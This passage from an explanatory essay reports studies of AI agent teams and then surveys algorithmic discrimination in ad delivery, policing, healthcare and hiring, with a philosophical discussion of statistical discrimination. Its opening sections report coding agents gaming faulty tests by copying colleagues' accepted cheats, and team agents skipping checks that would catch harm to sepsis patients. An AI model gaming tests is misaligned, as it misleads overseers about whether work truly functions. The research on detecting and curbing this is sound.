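Cheating also began without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of agents in teams with an empty record, only 4 of 68 did. Since no honest solution can pass, cheating is the best choice for an agent that wants only to have its code accepted, though it is a failure for one that is supposed to follow its instructions.

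Seeing a colleague's cheat may lead an agent to cheat because it shows *how* to pass the test or because the cheat's acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed. The experiments give evidence for both. When agents saw the same cheat with an added line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. The code had not changed, so the approval must have mattered. But 68% is far above the rate for agents working alone. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

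Warnings from honest teammates helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. In another experiment, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. A single planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of this gap could exist because some problems were easier to cheat on than others, so the experiments that changed only a label or a message are stronger evidence about causes. When honest agents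 posted warnings, the final share of other agents that cheated was 12% instead of 30%.

The habit only partly carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

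Models also differed greatly in how often they cheated. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such an outbreak would start in ordinary use.

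### When checking is nobody's job

A team can also do harm when no member does anything wrong. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how to trade lives against money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 already costs $1,445 on average.

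Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task poorly predicted its gap on the other.

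Srinivasan and colleagues' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task.

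Game theory has a rational version of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every member of a group gains 10 points if someone checks the whole system, and anyone who checks loses 2. An agent working alone will always check. Eight agents who cannot coordinate will each rely partly on the others. In the equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy, each checks about 21% of the time, and nobody checks 16% of the time. The Claude agents were probably not making this calculation. The manager had given each programmer one part of the program, and users usually want agents to stay within their assigned task.

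In either case, making one agent responsible should help. The researchers tried this by naming one programmer safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. They also had the manager write a document of safety requirements for the whole system. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
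|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The lead alone closed the gap on the sepsis task but made almost no difference on the news task. Combining the lead with the document worked most reliably. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The volunteer's dilemma suggests that a lead may work better because it knows nobody else will do the check.

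In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics scores above a single agent's. With most of the other models, teams without the lead scored only slightly below a single agent.

The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the effects on safety scores are causal. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker because it comes from a language model that read the transcripts already knowing how each run had turned out, which may have influenced what it found. A higher safety score is not always better, since a program that treated every patient would score perfectly and ignore the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore used the single agent's trade-off as their standard. They tested only Claude models, so it is unknown whether a safety lead would help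 teams built on other models.

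## Discrimination by deployed systems

Some deployed systems determine who sees a job advertisement, where police patrol or which patients get extra care. Outsiders can rarely inspect these systems or control their training data, so it is harder than in the laboratory to tell whether a gap between groups comes from what the system optimises or from bias in the data.

### Job advertisements in a neutral auction

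Facebook auctions each chance to show someone an advertisement. Suppose an advertiser wants clicks on a job advertisement, and other companies compete harder for women's attention. A place in a man's feed costs 1 cent and a place in a woman's costs 1.5 cents. Men click 2% of the time and women 2.4%, so a click costs 50 cents from a man and 62.5 cents from a woman. An algorithm that buys the cheapest clicks, with no estimate of who suits the job, will show the advertisement to men for as long as it can find places in their feeds, even though women are more likely to click.

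In *Algorithmic bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) field-tested an advertisement for science and technology careers that they intended to reach men and women equally. Fewer women saw it because younger women are a prized audience and cost more to reach.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran the same advertisement for the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50 to test the effect of price. A higher budget allows higher bids, which should reach more of the viewers who are expensive to advertise to. Suppose there are equal numbers of advertising slots seen by men and by women, and rival bids are spread evenly from 0 to 10 cents for the men's slots and from 2 to 12 cents for the women's. A bid of 4 cents wins 40% of the men's slots and 20% of the women's, so 67% of the viewers are men. A bid of 8 cents wins 80% and 60%, and the share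 of men falls to 57%. In the experiment, the share of men fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones.

Price was only part of the cause, because Facebook also favours advertisements it predicts a user will find relevant. Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so every advertisement faced the same competition. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

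These differences did not depend on how viewers responded. The researchers made pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square, though software could still read them. Across all US users, advertisements with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests had audiences that were about 60% men, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female ones. Facebook was evidently classifying the pictures automatically.

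The relevance and price effects both come from seeking as many clicks as possible for the money, but they work differently. The system predicts relevance by using labels, or behaviour that goes with them, to infer the hidden trait, whether someone will click. The predictions may be accurate on average and still keep the advertisement from a woman who wants to be a lumberjack. Ali and colleagues could not see Facebook's training data, so they could not tell how much of the skew was inherited from past bias. The price effect is closer to Black's model of job search, in which some employers' tastes change what is profitable for other employers, and it involves no inference about the viewer.

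### A new objective for housing advertisements

In 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a US government lawsuit over housing ads. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to reduce disparities in who sees housing ads (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms*). It also volunteered to use the system for job and credit ads (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*).

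The system compares each group's share of an advertisement's views with its share of all the advertising views that the target audience receives. If men account for half of all those views but only 40% of the advertisement's views, the variance is 10%, because that share of the advertisement's views would have to move from women to men. The system then raises or lowers bids to close the gap. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, the variance must be below 10% by gender for 91.7% of advertisements and by estimated race for 81%.

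In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of advertisements, one with the system and one without. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. This comparison somewhat favors the system, because the researchers estimated the target from the average audience of the advertisements that used it. The change in a single advertisement is clearer evidence. An advertisement for a hair product had an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it, when it was declared as housing.

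Declaring the same advertisement as a job or credit offer still produced an audience that was 55–60% Black. Meta's voluntary extension therefore removed much less of the skew than the one the settlement required, at least for this advertisement.

On average, Meta's system also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, fewer people in both groups saw it. The settlement counts views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. Imana and colleagues instead split the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. A better objective can therefore reduce the gap without reducing the number of people reached. Under the agreement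 with the U.S. Department of Justice, court oversight of Meta ran only until June 27, 2026.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook reinforced stereotypes by showing job advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). That October, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also ruled that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements indirectly discriminated by sex, a finding that Meta rejected (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

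Kumararajah reports in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that, in the French case, Facebook showed ads for mechanics' jobs almost exclusively to men and ads for preschool teaching jobs mainly to women. Prices alone can't easily explain this, because if women cost more to reach, both ads would shift towards men. Predictions of who will find each ad relevant can shift one ad towards men and the other towards women. The watchdog gave Meta three months to propose corrective measures.

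### Patrols that find crime where they look

In policing, deployed systems are most likely to come to discriminate by learning from limited experience. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records list six crimes in district A and four in district B. Each day, one patrol goes to the district with more recorded crime and finds a crime half the time. After 100 days, the records will show about 56 crimes in A and still 4 in B.

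A less extreme rule doesn't fix the problem. If the patrol divides its time in proportion to the original records, it spends 60 days in A and 40 in B, and finds about 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. The totals are then 36 and 24, so A still has 60% of the recorded crime. The department could correct for this only by counting crimes per day of patrol, which gives 0.5 in both districts.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) proves that if one district has even slightly more crime and the police learn only from what patrols find, all patrols will eventually go there. Including crimes reported by residents weakens this feedback loop but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes giving a discovered crime less weight the more often patrols visit the district, which works much like counting crimes per patrol.

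Optimising for crimes found can therefore create a gap between equal districts, and biased records make it worse. But the evidence for this comes from mathematics and simulation. PredPol, the product that Ensign and colleagues modelled, was meant for crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary, and the feedback loop should be weaker for those crimes.

In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols guided by an algorithm and patrols guided by human analysts. Two of the three researchers had helped found PredPol. The trial suggests the algorithm was no worse than the analysts in this respect, but both may have relied on records that earlier patrols had skewed. A direct test would be to send some patrols to randomly chosen districts and compare what they find with predictions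 based on the records.

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, the kind Ensign and colleagues studied.

### Predicted cost in place of need

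A system can also disadvantage a group while accurately predicting what its designers built it to predict. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care a year, but one has trouble getting appointments and receives only $8,000. An algorithm that accurately predicts cost will rank this patient lower. If a programme of extra help accepts only patients with a predicted cost above $9,000, it will turn away the one who is already getting too little care.

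*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used commercial algorithm, using data on about 50,000 patients at a large hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. If Black and white patients had needed to be equally sick to qualify, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

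The algorithm predicted cost from each patient's records, and race was not one of its inputs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, partly because the data reflected unequal access to care and partly because the algorithm was designed to predict cost. More data of the same kind would only have made the cost predictions more precise. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a combination of cost and health instead, the excess illness among Black patients fell by 84%. This figure comes from patient records rather than a trial, so it doesn't measure how much care changed.

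In 2024, the US government adopted a rule requiring healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by tools of this kind.

### Language models that read applications

Researchers usually audit hiring models by changing the name on an otherwise identical application. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, for 6,006 real job postings. Thirteen models also judged 48,048 pairs of one man and one woman. The table shows the differences in invitation rates in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning that the model invited white applicants or men more often.

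| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No gap below half a point in this table is statistically significant after correcting for the number of models. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in the study that favoured white applicants or men. Most of the others favoured Black applicants or women, and a few showed no reliable gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods first overcorrected the bias in human text and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but the evidence is a single model from 2023 and a comparison of finished models, which can't show what caused the change.

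Individuals can also be greatly affected even when the average gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black applicants by 3 points, but changing the name changed its decision in 3,643 pairs (15%). In about 1,460 of these, the white applicant got the interview. Some of these reversals may have been caused by a particular name rather than by race, but they are still unfair to the applicants.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, reached a different result for gender. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women in six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates were 1.0 to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Differences by race were less consistent.

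Besides changing the names in these versions, the researchers gave the men adjectives such as "decisive" and the women adjectives such as "empathetic". They tested the effects of gender and wording separately using 300 résumés and four models. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one playing the senior expert. Male-coded wording raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. Much of the gap was therefore a response to how the résumés described people, which could matter in practice if men and women describe themselves differently.

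Both audits can be right because they measured different decisions. A model asked to estimate a salary may predict what employers usually pay, and so repeat an existing pay gap, even if it would invite more women to interviews. Keita and colleagues cite other conflicting results. In one earlier study, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. In another, by Karvonen and Marks, simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context, and some models favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 points.

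The wording of the job posting may matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that assertive language in a posting lowered female candidates' scores, and that more communal language partly reversed this. Gao and colleagues gave their models only the employer, job title, place and date of each posting, so they could not detect this effect.

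The models in these audits received no reward for choosing good workers and no feedback on how their choices turned out. Their bias must therefore come from earlier training or the prompt, not from optimising the hiring decision. Phelps's model of discrimination requires accurate beliefs, but the audits can't establish whether the AI models' beliefs were accurate because the fictitious applicants never do the job.

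### Learning only from the people hired

A hiring system that keeps learning from its results could get stuck, as language models did in the hiring game, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested a remedy on a large company's past applications. A standard algorithm trained on earlier results picked applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters chose, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. An algorithm that gave a bonus to applicants it was unsure about also improved on the recruiters' choices, while selecting more Black and Hispanic applicants.

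This study is some of the best evidence from outside invented tasks that more exploration can reduce a hiring gap. But the researchers simulated both algorithms on historical records, so the study doesn't show how often deployed hiring systems get stuck.

There is even less field evidence for the other routes. For example, a screening tool could learn to gain recruiters' approval by ranking their preferred groups higher, but the audits of job screening did not let the models learn from recruiters' approval. They also did not let several employers' systems interact, which a test for coordination would require.

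### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US court case about automated hiring has not yet established whether the tools discriminate. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was rejected every time (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let claims of disparate impact proceed, which concern neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. The court also accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

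The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, and that the tools therefore learn to favor people who resemble current staff. Workday disputes this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with the job's requirements and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the tools could have an unequal effect, as the healthcare algorithm did without using race. Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

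In June 2026, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. As a result, the case lacks much of the evidence that could settle the matter. That month the court also let claims under California law go ahead, and in July it refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims.

In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation.

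Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing whether or not a feature made the odds worse for some groups. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A proper test would compare how often similar applicants from each group advanced with the feature on and off.

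The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. They concern whether the applicants can sue together, so even then the court may not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate.

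## Whether rational discrimination is justified

We can explain why an employer discriminates without settling whether the employer is entitled to do so. An employer who turns down teal candidates because fewer of them have the right skills might defend the decision like this.

1. The belief about the group is accurate.
2. It is rational to use accurate evidence when judging a member of the group.
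3. It is permissible to act on a rational belief.
4. So it is permissible to treat members of the group differently because of that belief.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three lines. Often the belief about the group is false, or true only because employers' low expectations made it true, as in Coate and Loury's model. Cases are harder when the belief is accurate and the employer did nothing to make it so.

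### Using and ignoring base rates

A base rate is how common something is in a population, and ignoring it is a well-known error. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, takes an example from a CIA handbook. In an area where 85% of the fighter planes are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian, a pilot who identifies planes correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian one. Out of 100 planes, he would identify 29 as Cambodian, and only 12 of those would be. The chance that he is right is 41%, though most people put it well above half.

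Gendler compares this with a 1995 incident involving the Black historian John Hope Franklin. The night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member, and nearly all the attendants were Black, so the woman's guess fitted the base rate. But the attendants all wore uniforms and Franklin did not. She ignored this good evidence about him as an individual, so the real case is a poor example of rational discrimination. A better test is a version in which clothing doesn't show who is an attendant.

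In Gendler's view, people who reject racial inequality are at a disadvantage whether or not they use such base rates. If they ignore the base rates, they discard relevant evidence. In experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, most participants accepted higher insurance premiums for riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that risk correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up. For people who absorb the base rates, the associations come to mind automatically, and suppressing them takes effort. In studies by Jennifer Richeson, white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a Black person than after talking to a white one. Gendler concludes that it seems impossible to be both rational and equitable in a society structured by race.

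This is too pessimistic, because later attempts to replicate this kind of mental exhaustion have often found little or no effect, and the effort of suppressing an association does not make the base rate wrong to use. People can also know a base rate and decline to act on it. Gendler herself notes that someone could take the neighbourhood data into account and still want insurers to spread the cost evenly, because racial inequality produced the difference in risk.

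People also use base rates when they should not. *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion* reports experiments with 5,138 participants in which the accurate judgement was also the fair one and required ignoring group differences. Participants relied on those differences anyway. As in Phelps's formula, a rational judge with good enough evidence about an individual does not need the group average.

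### Moral encroachment

Some philosophers deny that a belief like the woman's is rational, even if the statistics strongly support it. They defend moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes of a belief can affect how much evidence it needs. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu imagines a club where everyone dresses alike, with 500 guests, 5 of them Black, and 50 staff, all Black. A Black man there has a 91% chance (50 in 55) of being staff. A 90% chance of rain is enough to believe that it will rain, so 91% would seem to be enough to believe that he is staff.

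Basu replies that how much evidence a belief needs depends on what is at stake. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish has no nuts, someone who merely dislikes nuts can believe it, but someone with a deadly allergy should not. Assuming that a Black man is staff, in a place that long excluded Black members, risks wronging him, so that belief also needs stronger evidence. Basu thinks the belief can wrong him even if it is true and nobody acts on it.

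Bolinger's argument in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* relies more on the consequences of mistakes. To accept a claim, in Bolinger's sense, is to take it for granted and stop considering that it might be false. When the evidence is only statistical, this is rational only if the remaining chance of error does not affect what one should do. Suppose that handing a coat check to a member of staff saves a guest 1 unit of trouble, while handing it to a fellow guest does *h* units of harm. In Basu's club, the guess that someone is staff is right ten times for every time it is wrong, so if *h* is above 10, it is better to wait for someone who is clearly staff.

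One such insult might do less harm than that, but many people make the same guess about the same individuals throughout their lives, and together these mistakes deprive them of status and opportunities. Bolinger argues that this gives each person a stronger reason not to add to the pattern. The same reasoning permits some guesses. A guest may walk over to someone who looks like staff if a nameplate will show whether the guess is right before either of them speaks. And if Franklin had worn a staff uniform to a Halloween party for fun, he would have had little reason to complain about being mistaken for staff.

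Sarah Moss, whose view Basu also describes, holds that people who judge an individual from group statistics must keep in mind that the individual may be an exception. She considers failing to do so both a moral and an intellectual fault.

### The critics' replies

Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, argues that ordinary standards of evidence, without any appeal to morality, explain much of what is wrong with drawing conclusions about a person from group statistics. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one dies, the evidence supports believing that a yellow bird *probably* died, but not that a yellow bird did. Likewise, the statistics at the club support only the belief that the man is probably staff.

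Gardiner also thinks that moral encroachment can recommend strange combinations of beliefs. For example, a kind teacher might believe that half the class will do better than average but refuse to believe that anyone will do worse, which would be poor reasoning.

Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, question whether the belief itself is what wrongs the person. In their example, a union organiser visits a club where most people of her ethnicity are staff. She assumes a man of that ethnicity is staff and introduces herself, hoping to recruit him, but he is a member and an eminent scholar. Her evidence and her mistake are like those of the woman at the Cosmos Club, yet it is far from clear that she has wronged him. This suggests that the woman wronged Franklin mainly by how she treated him.

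They also argue that if moral stakes affect beliefs, they must also affect probabilities, and that this conflicts with the rules of probability. If a guest at Basu's club knows that 50 of the 55 Black people present are staff, but out of moral caution gives each of them only a 70% chance of being staff, those chances add up to 38.5 staff instead of 50.

The dispute matters less for an agent that acts on probabilities, as the rowing agent does. Such an agent never has to conclude that a person who is 91% likely to be staff is staff. It can keep the accurate probability and still wait for a uniformed attendant, if it takes the harm of a mistake into account. The stronger moral objection is therefore to the claim that acting on a rational belief is permissible.

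### When acting on an accurate belief is wrong

A belief gives an agent a reason to act only in combination with a goal. The rowing agent is rewarded for its own crossings but not for those of the skilled teal rower it leaves on the bank, so its choice can be optimal for it without being fair.

Discrimination in criminal trials could reduce crime and may still be unjustified. Gendler cites an argument that if crime rates differ between groups, courts could reduce crime by convicting members of the higher-crime group on weaker evidence, though they would also convict more innocent people from that group. Amy Farmer and Dek Terrell estimated that equalising the risk of wrongful conviction would lead to about 1,900 more murders a year in the United States. Someone who trusts this estimate can still think that an innocent defendant is entitled to the same standard of proof as anyone else. But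 equal treatment would also harm the higher-crime group, since many of the additional victims would belong to it.

Philosophers disagree about what makes statistical discrimination wrong when it is wrong. One answer is that it fails to treat people as individuals. Jody Armour, whom Gardiner quotes, objects that predicting behaviour from race reduces people to "predictable objects". This answer explains the skilled teal rower's complaint, but a strict version of it would rule out almost every prediction. Even a good test score is evidence of skill only because other people with good scores have turned out to be skilled. A more plausible version requires a reasonable effort to find and use evidence about the individual. The boat-game learners with memory failed to meet this requirement when they still chose by colour in the last race.

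Deborah Hellman argues that people have a duty not to compound earlier injustice. If past discrimination kept teal workers from training, an employer who rejects them for lack of training adds a new harm to the old one. But an employer who tests each worker and ignores colour does the same, so the duty does not explain what is especially wrong with judging by group.

In earlier work, Hellman argued that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its social meaning and history, not on the intent of the person doing it. This account fits the Cosmos Club case well, because mistaking Franklin for a servant continued a long history of treating Black people as subordinate. It fits the job advertisement less well. Fewer women saw the advertisement because showing ads to women cost more, and this could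 harm women without demeaning them.

### Pricing insurance by age

The case for allowing some statistical discrimination is strongest where these objections are weak, as when insurers charge young drivers more for car insurance. Suppose an average driver costs an insurer $1,200 a year for the first ten years and $400 a year for the next forty. An insurer that prices by age charges each driver $12,000 over the first ten years and $16,000 over the next forty, or $28,000 in total. Charging everyone $560 a year also comes to $28,000 over fifty years. Ignoring interest, people who drive for all fifty years pay the same either way, because each of them spends time in both age groups.

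Race differs from age because someone who pays more because of race does so for life. Charging young drivers more also does little to suggest that they are worth less as people. At the single price, older drivers would pay $160 a year more than they cost to insure, so they would have a reason to buy less cover or move to an insurer that charged by age.

The defence of pricing by age has limits. A careful 20-year-old still pays for other people's accidents, and someone who stops driving at 30 never gets the lower premiums that older drivers pay. As an insurer learns more about how a person drives, it has less reason to rely on age. The argument about lifetimes also does not justify pricing by sex, because most people never change sex.

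### What the law allows

US and EU law both reject the general claim that accuracy makes discrimination acceptable. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that the generalisation was true but ruled the higher contributions unlawful, since employment law protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man. The ruling covers employers, and most US states still let car insurers use sex to set prices.

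The EU applies a similar rule to insurance itself. An exception in an EU directive had let member states permit different premiums for men and women if accurate data showed that sex was a decisive factor in the risk. In its *Test-Achats* judgment (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down this exception, effective December 2012. The judgment concerned only sex, and insurers in the EU can generally still base premiums on age.

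### Discrimination without a biased decision

The argument from accurate beliefs assumes that someone judges a group and acts on that judgement. Small and Pager (2020), in *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, object that economists miss discrimination by organisations and laws, where the choices of people today may hardly matter. Suppose a firm refused to hire teal workers until two years ago and now has 80 purple workers and 20 newer teal ones. If it has to cut 20 jobs and dismisses the newest staff first, every teal worker will go, because the firm's past discrimination kept them from being hired earlier. The rule ignores colour, and the manager who applies it need not dislike teal workers or believe anything about their skill.

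Onuchic replies that economic theory can describe some discrimination of this kind. Her survey covers models of social norms, such as Pęski and Szentes's, and models in which organisations choose rules that favour one group because those rules are efficient. But she concedes that these models don't fully capture what sociologists mean by institutional discrimination. The concession matters because the dismissal rule involves no belief about teal workers that could justify the outcome by being accurate. Anyone defending the rule has to defend the rule itself, for instance by arguing that long service deserves protection.

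Onuchic also answers the charge that economists who explain discrimination are justifying it. She points out that many models other than Phelps's describe traps that leave employers worse off too, and that employers can often change how they learn about workers. These points count against the conclusion a cynical reader might draw from Phelps, that discrimination is unfortunate but efficient and therefore not worth fighting.

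### Whether the theory encourages discrimination

Some readers may draw the cynical conclusion anyway. András Tilcsik tested this in a 2021 paper, which the Institute for Gender and the Economy summarises. More than 2,000 Americans with managerial experience read one of four texts: an account of statistical discrimination, the same account with critical commentary, an account of taste-based discrimination, or something unrelated. They then chose four of ten job candidates based on each one's first name, university, degree subject, grades and work experience.

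Participants who read about taste-based discrimination or an unrelated subject chose two women and two men on average. Those who read about statistical discrimination without criticism chose 45% women, or about one fewer woman in every five teams. They also thought stereotypes were more accurate and stereotyping was more acceptable. The critical commentary reduced these effects.

Because the texts differed in what they said about discrimination, the experiment is good evidence that the usual presentation can make people more willing to discriminate, at least for a short time. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it would occur in real hiring, where mistakes cost money. Some participants may also have taken the text as a hint about how to choose. The commentary said that beliefs about groups are often wrong and that stereotyping harms people who don't fit the stereotype, which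 suggests that presenting the theory does less damage when its limits are explained too.

### Whether copying others wrongs the group

Conformity raises a similar moral question. At the river, Cleo does best to copy the two agents ahead of her, who both picked purple, but this hides her own signal from everyone behind her. If she followed her signal instead, and everyone behind her knew it, her chance of being right would fall from 71% to 67%. Dev, just behind her, would have his chance rise from 71% to 76%, and everyone after him would gain at least as much. With a hundred agents behind her, their combined gain would far exceed her loss.

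It doesn't follow that she wrongs them by copying. Her choice leaves Dev no worse informed than if she had never come, so she fails to help him but doesn't harm him. She also withholds her evidence from everyone equally, whereas the teal candidate can complain that someone else got the seat because of colour.

Cleo has a stronger duty to help others when helping requires little sacrifice. If she could pick purple and also tell the others that her own signal pointed to teal, she would lose nothing and they would have her evidence. She therefore has much stronger reason to tell them her signal than to choose the option she thinks is worse.

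Bolinger's point about patterns also applies here. She compares people who rely on stereotypes to the torturers in an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, each of whom adds an imperceptible amount to the victims' pain. Disclosing one theatre owner's sales figures would hardly change anyone's mind, but a hundred owners who all withhold theirs can stay wrong for a long time. Whether they wrong one another depends on what they owe one another. Independent owners may owe one another nothing, but an adviser like Arthur Schlesinger, who kept his objections out of the Bay of Pigs meetings, had accepted a job that consisted largely of telling others what he knew.
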